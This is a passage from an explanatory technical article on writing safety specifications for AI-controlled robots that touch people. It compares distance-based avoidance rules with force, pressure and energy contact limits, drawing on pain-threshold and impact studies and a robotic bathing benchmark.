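# Specifying Permitted Contact and Harm Limits for Robots Controlled by AI

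## What it means to limit harm instead of forbidding contact

A safety specification for a robot states in writing what the robot may and may not do near people, precisely enough that an engineer can build to it and a tester can check the result. For a long time, the usual specification was to keep people out while the machine ran. *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), notes in its introduction that this often prevents companies from automating jobs in which a person has to step in. The problem is greater outside the factory, where the robot's whole job may be to touch someone. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey of the research, lists feeding, dressing, bathing, ultrasound scanning and massage among the tasks in which a robot touches a person who stays passive.

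A specification that limits harm lists the contacts the robot is permitted to make. For each one, it gives the purpose, the body region involved and a contact limit, which is the largest force, pressure or energy the contact may reach. It must also cover objects and situations that are dangerous at any force. The alternative is blanket avoidance, a rule that the robot must never touch a person or must stop whenever one is near.

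Suppose a robot helps an elderly woman at breakfast by passing her a cup of tea, steadying her arm as she stands up, and handing her the bread knife. The rule "Never touch a person" forbids steadying her arm. In practice it also forbids passing the cup, since her fingers are likely to touch the gripper while they both hold the cup. Yet the rule allows the robot to hold the knife out blade first and wait for her to close her hand on it, because the robot itself never touches her. Counting whatever the robot holds as part of the robot would forbid offering her the blade, but it would also forbid offering her the handle or the cup.

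Several kinds of robot could do this work. A collaborative arm, or cobot, is a jointed arm, usually light and with rounded edges, built for use beside people without a cage. A service robot does useful work for people outside industrial production and is often a wheeled base with one or two arms. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person, and the distinction between it and a service robot is loose. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) names Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies developing robots for places where people live and work. Some of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. No programmer writes those movements out beforehand, so nobody can check them line by line, and the limits on contact must be stated separately.

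### Hazard, harm and risk

"Harm", "hazard" and "risk" have fixed meanings in machine safety. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and engineers name hazards by the injury they expect, such as a cutting hazard or a crushing hazard. The IEC (2013) defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm.

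A bread knife is a hazard even in its drawer, and the harm is the cut it can cause. The risk depends on how often the robot's handovers go wrong and how deep the resulting cuts are. A gripper that brushes a sleeve every morning carries almost no risk because the contact does no harm, while a knife that slips once in ten thousand handovers may carry too much. Blanket avoidance reduces only the probability of contact, whereas a contact limit limits the severity of what follows and so still gives some protection when avoidance fails.

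Limiting harm requires a scale of injury severity. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale based on the general machine-safety standard ISO 12100, with an added lowest level for no injury.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No visible injury | Pain, or a dent in the skin, that fades |
| S1 | Minor, reversible injury that needs first aid | A shallow cut |
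| S2 | Reversible injury that needs professional medical care | A broken finger |
| S3 | Irreversible injury | An amputated finger |
| S4 | Death | A fatal stab wound |

Pain alone is rated S0, which this scale does not count as injury. Most limits in use are stricter and are set at the pain threshold, the load at which a person first reports that pressure has become painful. Kirschner and colleagues treat even a paper cut, an S1 injury, as unacceptable, in line with current standards, but they say this may change if roboticists begin to tolerate superficial cuts that happen rarely enough.

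Other scales divide injuries differently. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice dangerous actions by household robots, grades human injury in four levels, mostly by the treatment needed: no treatment, medical treatment such as stitches, hospital or emergency care, and anything life-threatening. Death and major trauma share the top level, and whether the injury heals does not affect the grade. "Level 3" therefore means different things on the two scales, which matters when using a severity figure from a household test in an industrial risk assessment.

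### Why contact happens, and how the load builds up

Contact is intended when the task calls for it, as when the robot steadies the woman's arm. It is incidental when the task does not need it but it is foreseeable because two bodies are working in a small space, as when she reaches for the sugar and her elbow bumps the robot's forearm. It is accidental when something has gone wrong, such as a sensor fault or a person using the robot in a way its makers ruled out. Terminology varies, and COVR, a European project that publishes test protocols for robot safety, uses a single category of unintended contact, which it attributes to failure or misuse.

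Incidental contact should have its own name because it is part of normal operation. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), accepts that collisions can happen even when collaborative work goes exactly as planned. DGUV's guidance for factories, *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), lists situations to expect: a worker reaches in by reflex, leans over to watch, or picks up a fallen part. A specification that covers only intended contact and faults sets no limit for contact in these situations.

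How the robot should respond depends on the kind of contact. The gripper should open when the woman takes hold of the cup, but it must not open when she bumps the arm while it carries hot tea, even if the pull on the gripper is similar. *Workspace monitoring and planning for safe mobile manipulation* (2020) describes a robot that releases an object when its joints register the person's grasp, and that uses the current stage of the task to judge whether a contact is intended. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) instead uses one neural network to detect contact and another to classify it as intentional or accidental. The arm then either yields to the person's push or moves away. Either method can misclassify a contact, so the contact limit must hold regardless of the classification.

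Engineers also classify contact by how the force develops. In transient contact, the robot briefly hits a body part that is free to move away. In quasi-static contact, the robot keeps pressing, typically with the body part trapped against something else. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots compares transient contact to a bump or knock and quasi-static contact to clamping. The two produce different readings on a force sensor. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2021) describes the force of an impact as rising quickly to a peak and then falling, and the force of a pinch as building slowly and then holding steady after the robot has stopped.

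*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) divides a typical collision into a brief impact, under half a second in the ISO definition, and a sustained phase after it. If the robot's arm swings into the woman's hip in the middle of the room, the sustained phase is a push and she steps back, but if the arm comes down on her hand on the worktop, it crushes her hand during that phase.

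Steadying her arm doesn't fit this scheme well. The contact is sustained, but nothing traps the arm and she wants the support. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli point out in a second article, *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (2026), that a limit on impact energy cannot cover this kind of contact, where the duration of the load, fatigue and recovery also matter. Washing someone adds sliding, which drags the skin sideways as well as pressing on it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact between people and machines, puts sliding contacts in a separate group.

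### Force, pressure and energy

Force is how hard one thing pushes on another, measured in newtons (N). A full one-litre bottle of water presses on the hand holding it with about 10 N. For *Forces generated in stabbing attacks* (2017), Nolan, Hainsworth and Rutty asked ten volunteers to push on an instrumented plate as they would in daily life. Pressing a lift button took about 27 N. A one-handed push, as if to open a door, averaged between 68 and 172 N, depending on the person's sex and which hand they used.

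Before those trials, Nolan and colleagues had used a testing machine to measure the smallest force needed to push various implements into a leg of pork. An all-purpose kitchen knife needed about 12 N, less than half the force a finger applies to a lift button. A steak knife needed about 41 N and a Phillips screwdriver about 234 N, while the flat-headed screwdriver did not go in.

What separates the button from the blade is pressure, the force divided by the area that carries it:

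p = F / A

*Guidelines for Robot-to-Human Handshake* (Cabibihan, El-Noamany and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of an average man's hand as about 19.3 cm long and 8.9 cm wide. If the palm takes up half the length, its area is roughly 86 cm². A force of 12 N spread evenly over the palm is 0.14 N per square centimetre, which a person would barely notice. If a knife point with an area of, say, 0.1 mm² applies the same force, it cuts the skin, because the pressure is 12,000 N per square centimetre, about 86,000 times higher.

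A pressure limit alone is not enough either. A large padded surface can push hard enough to overload deeper tissue or knock someone over while keeping the pressure very low, so DGUV requires a robot to stay under both a force limit and a pressure limit.

Energy, in joules (J), matters most for impacts. A moving mass m with speed v carries

E = ½ m v²

A 400 g mug of tea that falls 25 cm lands with about 1 J of kinetic energy. A robot arm with an effective mass of 3 kg (the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of contact) carries 1.5 J at one metre per second and a quarter of that at half the speed. Energy is convenient for engineers because a robot can estimate it from its own mass and speed before contact, whereas force and pressure arise only during contact. But as with force, the damage depends on how concentrated the energy is. In glancing blows to pigs' feet, which stood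 in for human hands, Kirschner and colleagues saw no cuts or abrasions at energies up to 2.68 J with a metal wedge, but with an unfinished metal edge this held only up to 0.78 J.

Physical assistance can involve as much force as it takes to push a kitchen knife through skin. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had 24 people aged 68 to 88 walk beside a wheeled robot with arms, either without contact or with one of three holds. The median force was 5.9 N when they linked arms with the robot, 9.0 N when they held its wrist and 14.3 N when they rested a forearm on its forearm. Participants liked the forearm hold best, rating it 8.9 out of 10, against 8.6 for walking without contact and 7.4 for linked arms. They were healthy and an operator steered the robot, so the ratings may not carry over to frail patients and a robot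 that acts alone. A limit of 15 N would allow typical forearm support, but it would also allow a kitchen knife to go through skin. A limit of 10 N would be just low enough to prevent that, but would rule out most forearm support. Because no single force limit works for both cases, the specification has to state what is touching the person. Nelson Shea raises the same difficulty in Control Design when she asks whether a robot too weak to hurt anyone is still acceptable once its job is to handle a knife.

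### Two ways for a specification to be wrong

A specification can forbid harmless contact or permit harmful behaviour, and a ban on all contact can do both. In a kitchen, such a ban would stop a robot from steadying someone with its hand but allow it to hold out a knife, as long as the knife touched no one.

Forbidding too much is the easier error to overlook, because it causes no accidents. Zanella and colleagues remark that keeping a robot switched off is a trivial way to avoid unsafe behaviour. A robot that stays off satisfies any rule that only lists things to avoid, but it doesn't help the woman get up from the table. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem, in which robots built only to avoid contact stop or back away so often that nobody can usefully work with them.

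Both failures appear in a robotic bathing experiment. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated person with soft tissue and joints that give way under load. Robots had to touch, push or scrub the person's forearm, upper arm or abdomen, with a contact limit of 35 N on the arm and 21 N on the abdomen. Each control method had 140 attempts.

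One controller, in which a language model chose among scripted movements, completed 102 of the 140 tasks, but only 79 of them within the limit. A planner called VoxPoser was far gentler, with a median peak force of 1.46 N, but it completed only 39 tasks, all within the limit. In most of its failures, it reached the arm but did not press or move enough to wash it. He et al. call this "safe but ineffective" and attribute it to planning whose only objective is a stand-in for safety.

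Of the 23 completed tasks that broke the limit, 22 stayed within published pain thresholds, the loads at which people begin to report pain. He and colleagues had deliberately set the limit at 35% of those thresholds to leave a margin. When they recomputed the results with the limit at the full thresholds, 101 of the 102 completed tasks passed. Raising the limit would allow more harmless washing but also risk more harm. Whether the cautious limit prevented harm in those 22 cases or forbade harmless washing depends on how far one trusts the pain data for the person in the bath, who may be old, thin-skinned or unable to complain.

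He and colleagues also tried a vision-language-action model, π0.5, without training it for the task. It completed one of 140 attempts, which is weak evidence about what such a model could do after training, but its failures are more useful. It made contact in 30 attempts, every time on the wrong part of the body, and in half of those the peak force was 15.4 N or less, below even the limit for the abdomen. A specification with only that force limit would have allowed those contacts. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people being cared for would not accept them. The researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with a robot touching 37 regions of the body. For practical help, people preferred the arms, hands and back and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals, a preference that a force limit cannot express.

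## Where rules based only on distance fail

Speed and separation monitoring is a common way to run a robot near people without a cage. It slows or stops the robot to keep a minimum distance from everyone nearby. It is one of four protective methods in ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots. Another, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. A fair test of distance rules should start with speed and separation monitoring because it is probably the best available method for avoiding all contact.

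### Working out the minimum distance

ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. It has to be long enough for the robot to stop before the two meet, even if the person is walking straight at it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula from the specification:

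S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

For example, a robot might move at 1 m/s, take 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, and travel 0.15 m while braking. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed the specification assumes when no sensor measures how fast people move.

| Term | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
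| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C, Z_d and Z_r | How far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor registers it (C), plus the errors in the measured positions of the person (Z_d) and the robot (Z_r) | 0.10 m together |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 0.99 m |

Nearly two-thirds of that distance comes from the person's walking, which the robot cannot control. The robot can only shorten the time she walks before it stops, by reacting faster or moving more slowly.

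While the robot works, the controller compares the gap between the robot and the person with the protective separation distance for the current speed. If the gap is too small, the robot slows down, which also reduces the distance it needs. If that is not enough, it stops and resumes once the person has moved away. Many installations simplify this. According to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), they typically divide the workspace into three areas by distance from the robot and do not measure the person's speed.

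Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write the formula so that the effect of speed is visible. For a robot with speed v, reaction time T and steady braking at a rate a, and a person walking at v_h, the distance is

S_p = v_h (T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

where C now includes the measurement errors. With the brakes from the example (a is about 3.3 m/s²), a robot moving at 2 m/s must stay 2.02 m away, and one moving at 0.5 m/s must stay 0.59 m away. At a crawl the distance is still 0.26 m, because the person covers 0.16 m during the reaction time and the 0.1 m allowance remains. The true figure is slightly worse, since the specification assumes 2 m/s for people closer than half a metre.

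Better sensing can shorten the distance a robot must keep from a person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that track the person continuously and let the robot keep working when they are only about 0.2 m away. But the required distance is above zero at every speed, so a moving robot that follows this rule can never deliberately touch anyone.

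### Digit 5

Agility Robotics unveiled a two-legged robot called Digit 5 in September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), it loads machines, sorts parts and inspects items, and can carry up to 50 pounds (about 23 kg). Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told the reporter that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each one needs its own walled area.

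Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, published before Digit 5's launch, uses the term "cooperative safety" for a robot that shares a space with people without barriers, at a safe distance. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the launch statement, which says that Digit 5 monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response varies "depending on exactly what sort of human presence is detected". In the promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

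Sitting down is a sensible response for a robot with legs. A robot balancing on two feet needs power to stay up, so it can't simply stop the way an arm bolted to a table can. Agility says one earlier version of its robot would fall over if it lost its connection to its external safety controller.

None of Digit 5's listed jobs involves touching a person, so keeping away from people slows its work but has few other drawbacks. At the breakfast table, the same behaviour would defeat the robot's purpose, because it would stop or sit down just as the woman reached for its arm.

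### Lost work

How much time a robot loses by avoiding people depends on how often they come near. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran a two-armed robot without a fence on a live production line for electric motors. It stopped when anything entered its work area and slowed to 70% of normal speed when anything entered a surrounding strip 0.3 to 0.6 m wide. An operator needed to load parts or collect motors only every 12 to 15 minutes. The robot took 159 s per motor when undisturbed, and it finished 108 motors in about 5 hours 10 minutes, or roughly 172 s each. Pauses, slowdowns and other interruptions therefore added about 8% to the time per motor, which seems a modest delay for working without a fence.

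The trade-off is harder in busy surroundings. Bajrami and colleagues explain that a large protective zone lets the robot move fast, but people walking past keep entering it, and the robot has to stop and restart each time. A small zone causes fewer stops but requires a lower speed or harder braking, and a heavy arm may be unable to brake harder. The researchers recorded where people stood in two factory cells over several shifts and found them mostly in a compact area in front of the work. For one cell, they proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. They call these results indicative because they studied only two cells, but the results suggest that some of the lost productivity comes from badly sized zones rather than from keeping a distance at all.

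Bricher and Müller measured how much time a robot loses by slowing down too early. Their robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on the same block. The cycle took over 15% less time with the best of four camera-based methods for locating the worker than with a standard laser scanner, and up to 35% less than when the robot always moved slowly. The comparison involved one person and one task, and it leaves out the time lost to full stops because the robot could continue at reduced speed beside the worker in all three set-ups.

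Scalera and colleagues (2022), whose work Bajrami and colleagues cite, report a much larger figure. Recalculating the zones continuously cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones, though under idealised sensing. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey in which 75% of German companies that install robot systems said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

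In all these factory examples, the robot can finish the job once the person leaves. Some household tasks can be rearranged. For example, the robot could put the cup of tea on the table, back away and let the woman pick it up. It could also stop and let her take the cup from its gripper, but the gripper would have to open while her fingers were around the cup, and the engineer would have to argue that an opening gripper is not a hazardous moving part. Washing someone or steadying them as they stand up can't be rearranged, because the robot has to touch the person to do the job.

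### Errors in sensing and prediction

The formula protects people only if its inputs are accurate. Bricher and Müller compared their camera system's output with motion-capture markers on a person's body. Within 4 m of the camera, the methods that identify body parts measured depth to within about 15 cm. At 6 m, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. One method lost track of partly hidden limbs, and another failed to detect people in certain poses. Outstretched arms were hard to detect when the person sat far from the camera, roughly the position of someone reaching across a breakfast table.

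Suppose the camera puts the woman half a metre further away than she is. The robot in the worked example starts to react when it measures her distance as 0.99 m, but she is actually 0.49 m away. If she keeps walking at 1.6 m/s, they collide about 0.2 s later, when the arm is still moving at about 0.7 m/s. The 0.1 m allowance for such errors is far too small. Raising it to half a metre would fix this case, but the robot would then have to be almost 1.4 m away from everyone to move at its normal speed.

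Each extra tenth of a second before the robot reacts also adds 0.26 m to the required distance in the example, because the robot and the person both keep moving. A person who trips towards the robot may also move faster than the assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Pagliarani and colleagues list poor prediction of people's movements, delayed feedback and loss of sight of the person among the reasons active safety systems fail.

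ISO requires a protective stop when the safety-related parts of the control system detect a failure in themselves. The robot may restart only after a deliberate action, with the operator outside the shared workspace. ISO wrote this rule for factories, where it is reasonable. But a woman leaning on the robot when it stops may be unable to leave the workspace without its help. The stop also does not protect against failures that the system does not detect, such as when a camera gives a wrong distance measurement with high confidence.

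### What happens once contact occurs

A distance rule sets no limit on force, pressure or energy, so it can't be used to tell whether the arm in the example, hitting the woman at 0.7 m/s, would bump her harmlessly or break her wrist. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that even a robot that looks soft can put harmful loads on a person, for example through its speed, its weight or energy stored in its springs. They argue that a safety case must cover the time before, during and after contact.

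Once the robot touches a person, the distance is zero and the rule requires the robot to stop. Stopping may be enough in open space, but it is the wrong response if the arm has trapped the person's hand against a worktop. The force of a pinch does not ease when the robot stops, so the arm may keep crushing the hand. To release the hand, the arm must move while touching the person, which the rule forbids.

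An engineer can add a release routine that acts during contact, but the routine needs a force at which to trigger and a limit on how hard the arm may press in the meantime. The specification then includes a contact limit, though perhaps one that nobody has checked against injury data.

Backing away can also be the wrong response. If the robot is supporting some of the woman's weight as she stands, letting go may make her fall. A humanoid that sat down at that moment could pull her down with it.

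### A knife and a sponge at the same distance

The formula has no term for what the robot is holding. A robot moving at 1 m/s must stay 0.99 m from the woman whether it is carrying a bread knife or a wet sponge. This is far too strict for the sponge, since washing her requires contact. It may be about right for the knife, but only while the robot is moving.

ISO's distance rule applies only to *moving* hazardous parts, so a robot that has stopped with a blade pointing outwards complies even if a person then walks into the blade. The person could easily supply enough force to be injured, since an ordinary push was several times stronger than the force a kitchen knife needed in Nolan and colleagues' tests.

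The motor factory had a similar hazard. One of the robot's arms held a gripper and the other a soldering iron, and the same stop zone covered both. Stopping the arms removes the danger of a collision, but the iron stays hot and can still burn someone.

The ISO specification does tell whoever assesses the risks to consider sharp edges on tools and workpieces, and hot materials. The assessor can then require a blade guard, or a larger zone whenever the robot holds a knife. This works reasonably well in a factory cell, where the robot uses the same few tools every day. In a kitchen, the robot may pick up a knife, a sponge and a pan of boiling water within a few minutes, so the assessor cannot set precautions in advance for one fixed tool. The robot would need software that recognises dangerous objects, and a rule for what to do about each one.

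### The case for keeping a distance

Distance is still a good rule for robots that should not touch people at all, such as large industrial arms. Bricher and Müller note that most robots built for heavy loads lack sensors for limiting power and force. An arm with an effective mass of 100 kg moving at 1 m/s has 50 J of kinetic energy. It would have to slow to about 0.17 m/s to match the 1.5 J of a 3 kg arm moving at 1 m/s. That might make it useless for its job, so it makes more sense to let it work fast and keep people away.

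Humanoids can also fall. If a 60 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, gravity releases about 410 J. Limits on how hard its hands may press do not reduce that energy. Agility kept its earlier robots behind barriers because of "motion and stability risks", and Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. The separation has to allow for the robot's height as well as its braking distance, because a robot 1.7 m tall can fall on someone standing 0.99 m away.

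Learned control is another reason for caution. The vision-language-action model in He and colleagues' bathing experiment touched the wrong part of the body every time it made contact, although it had no training for the task. A distance rule can be enforced without understanding why a model chose a movement, because a separate system can stop the robot whatever the model commands. Agility describes fitting its robots with a dedicated safety computer for such cases.

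However, the separate system can only be as reliable as its own sensing. Kim and colleagues used a neural network to detect people, and describe it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. Bajrami and colleagues left the factory's existing laser scanner in control and used their camera only to advise the engineer. The companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise.

The last argument is that a visitor, a child or a colleague walking past has not consented to being touched, and a painless touch can still be unwelcome. Keeping a distance addresses that objection, but keeping contact below the pain threshold does not.

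These arguments are strong, but each depends on a condition: the machine is heavy or fast, it may fall, nobody has tested its controller, or the person has not agreed to contact. None of these conditions holds for a light, stable arm with a tested controller that is steadying a woman who has asked for help. The arguments therefore support distance as the default, with exceptions for contacts that someone has specified and tested.

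Supporters of strict avoidance could reply, with some justification, that exceptions complicate a simple rule and that complicated rules fail in unforeseen ways. The factories in Bajrami and colleagues' study were reluctant to change a safety concept that had passed its acceptance tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment. For a robot that loads machines, the simpler rule may well be worth some lost time. But strict avoidance would rule out most of a care robot's job, so the extra assessment is hard to escape.

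Some evidence suggests that combining distance rules with contact limits works. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) compared distance rules, force limits and combinations of them in one mock collaborative task. Performance was best when the robot ran at full speed until a person came within a set distance, then slowed to a speed that met the contact limits, and halted only if the person's head came too close to certain parts of the robot. The contact limits let the robot keep working near a person. A mock task cannot establish that this arrangement is safe in a home.

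Changing from one rule to the other needs its own safeguards. ISO calls transitions between methods of collaborative operation "particularly critical" and requires that the robot pose no unacceptable risk during them. The breakfast robot would have to slow down before it came within 0.99 m of the woman. Before it was allowed to touch her, it would also have to confirm that it was holding nothing sharp and that she wanted its help. If it could not confirm both, it would have to keep its distance.

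## How pain and injury thresholds are measured

If a robot is allowed to touch people, its specification needs a figure for how hard it may touch them. The figures in use come largely from German experiments in which researchers pressed on or struck volunteers until the contact began to hurt.

The first limits came from a survey of the literature, not from such experiments. *Design of workplaces with collaborative robots* (2009), from BGIA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, gives force and pressure limits for 15 regions of the body. It allows injuries up to level 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade accident injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable), but rules out fractures and deep, bleeding wounds. The institute expected later research to correct its numbers.

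### The Mainz study

The insurers then paid for measurements at the University of Mainz. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 40 of them from metalworking firms, at 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf.

A machine pushed a square tip, about 1.4 cm across with rounded edges, straight into the skin. The force rose by 5 N per second, or by 2 N per second at the more delicate temple, chewing muscle and neck. The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure became just noticeably painful, and the tip drew back. Each volunteer went through three rounds at each point, more than 80 presses in total, usually over two days. A thin film on the tip recorded how the pressure varied across it.

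The median pain threshold was 15 N at the chewing muscle, with the middle 80% of volunteers between 9 and 26 N. It was 58 N at the pad of the forefinger, with the middle 80% between 35 and 102 N. So even among healthy adults, the less sensitive could take about three times as much force as the more sensitive before it hurt. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the others, and age made little difference.

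The presses left 16 slight bruises in 12,047 measurements, none of them in the first round. Muttray and colleagues concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping a healthy person. They also caution that a threshold in newtons looks like a physical quantity but represents a human sensation.

### Which percentile became the limit

ISO based its pressure limits on the Mainz data. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, those limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds. At these limits, 75% of people already feel some pain, though the percentile is easy to misread as the share of people protected from it.

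The limits protect more sensitive people less well. ISO allows a pressure of 270 N/cm² on the forefinger pad of the weaker hand, but a tenth of the Mainz volunteers felt pain there at 84 N/cm² or less.

In the same article, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues fitted a formula to their own, later measurements. It gives the share of people who feel pain at or below a load y:

P(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) / α))

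Here x is the share of men in the group, and β₀, β₁ and α come from the data for each point on the body. For a slow press on the breastbone with a blunt pad, β₀ is 3.61, β₁ is 0.64 and α is 0.30. The researchers propose a limit of 80 N there, based on a workforce that is 70% male. According to the formula, 80 N would cause pain in about 61% of men (x = 1) and 93% of women (x = 0). The limit would have to be about 19 N to spare nine women in ten. Only 13 women took that test, so the exact figures are not very reliable, though the difference between the sexes at this point on the body was clear.

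The result for the forearm is more encouraging in the breakfast-table example. The same calculation for women gives about 35 N, well above the median of 14.3 N that older volunteers applied to a robot's forearm when they leaned on it for support.

ISO's force limits have a different origin. They came from a BGIA survey whose criterion was minor injury, including bruises, although people often describe the ISO limits as pain limits. For slow pressing, the force limits are within 10 N of BGIA's figures in every body region that both lists cover. On the forearm, ISO allows 160 N, and the formula predicts that more than nine in ten people of either sex would feel pain at that force.

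### Impacts

The Mainz team applied only slow pressure. To study blows, the insurers turned to the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) summarize three studies that ran from 2015 to 2019. DGUV (2018) describes the second, project FP 0411, which produced limits for 21 body parts and estimated the rest by statistical grouping. The third, FP 0430, added the head, chest and abdomen.

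The team built a pendulum that weighed either 6.5 or 16.5 kg, roughly the effective mass of a collaborative arm in a collision. An experimenter let it swing into the volunteer, caught it on the rebound and released it again from slightly higher, adding 0.05 m/s each time, or 0.01 m/s for the head. The experimenter repeated this until the volunteer said "stop" or the pendulum reached its top speed of 1.25 m/s. The threshold lies between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the team took the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones, because people tense their muscles when they expect a blow.

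Doctors had the team test the arms and legs first and move on to the head and chest only after those tests had proved harmless. They ruled out testing the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a blow might make a volunteer pass out and fall. The proposed limit for the neck muscle is therefore an estimate, 1.2 times the value for the temple.

Across all the pressing and impact tests, 112 people gave about 29,000 measurements, and nobody suffered even a slight injury. As expected, people tolerated more force in a blow than in a slow press, with limits 1.8 times as high on average for a blunt pad. The ratio varied a lot, however. The limit rose only from 97 to 115 N on the shoulder muscle, but from 151 to 391 N on the forefinger pad. ISO doubles the slow-pressing limit for short impacts, and Zanella and colleagues describe that factor as consistent with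 the evidence. This is true of the average, but the factor looks too high for the upper arm, at least if the aim is to avoid pain.

### Disagreements over pressure

The Fraunhofer team also repeated the Mainz pressing test on 11 people, with the same kind of tip. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average nearly three times as high as the Fraunhofer ones. On the abdomen, the Mainz value was 335 N/cm², compared with 49 N/cm² in the Fraunhofer test. Behrens and colleagues point out that 335 N/cm² over even one square centimetre would mean a force of 335 N, whereas the Mainz team had measured about 36 N there.

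The film is the likely cause, because it did not reach the corners of the tip, where pressure tends to be highest. Both teams had to estimate the pressure there, and the Fraunhofer team ran out of money before it could check its method. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men and found pressures that were on average only 20% above the Fraunhofer ones. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but two of the three data sets suggest that ISO's pressure limits are too high. For the abdomen, ISO allows 140 N/cm² and the Fraunhofer team proposes 50 N/cm².

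Pain thresholds also vary with the size of the contact, and a larger tip doesn't always need more force to cause pain. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed three square tips against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at a mean of 20 N with a 7 mm tip, 64 N with a 14 mm tip and 32 N with a 24 mm tip. The 14 mm tip needed the most force at all six points. When the researchers numbed the skin with a cream, the thresholds rose for the small and large tips but not for the middle one. They suspect a shift from skin pain to deeper pain but leave the mechanism open. The Mainz, Korean and earlier Fraunhofer studies used the 14 mm tip, so an engineer can't safely assume that their thresholds hold for a gripper finger of another size.

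### The most pain a person will bear

People can bear much more force than it takes to cause pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) pressed on 40 healthy men in their twenties at the same 29 points, continuing after pain began until the volunteer could bear no more or felt that going further might injure him. The table gives the 75th percentile of the force at pain onset and at the maximum bearable pain, measured with a soft, blunt tip.

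| Point on the body | Pain begins | Most pain he will bear | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 111 N | 413 N | 3.7 |
| Chewing muscle | 36 N | 110 N | 3.0 |
| Shoulder joint | 45 N | 255 N | 5.6 |
| Forearm muscle | 45 N | 236 N | 5.2 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 96 N | 460 N | 4.8 |

A day or two later, a few of the men had red or bruised skin, but none needed treatment. The article rates every skin reaction below grade 3 on its five-point scale, although the captions to its sample photographs label some as grade 3. Most of the men were still tender at the base of the neck and on the breastbone, but only when someone pressed there.

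Han and colleagues argue that limits based on bearable pain would let robots work faster at little extra risk. The evidence for this seems weak, because it comes from 40 young men who could stop the test at any time. Pain is easier to bear when a person controls it than when a machine has pinned them against a wall, and the same force may cause more than redness on an older person's forearm.

### Crash tests

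None of these experiments could show the effects of a robot's impact at full speed, so researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used car crash-test methods. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, describes how they drove DLR's lightweight arm into a standard crash dummy at a motoring club's test centre. They then drove three industrial robots, the largest weighing 2,350 kg, into a simplified dummy head.

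Car engineers judge a blow to the head by the Head Injury Criterion:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5

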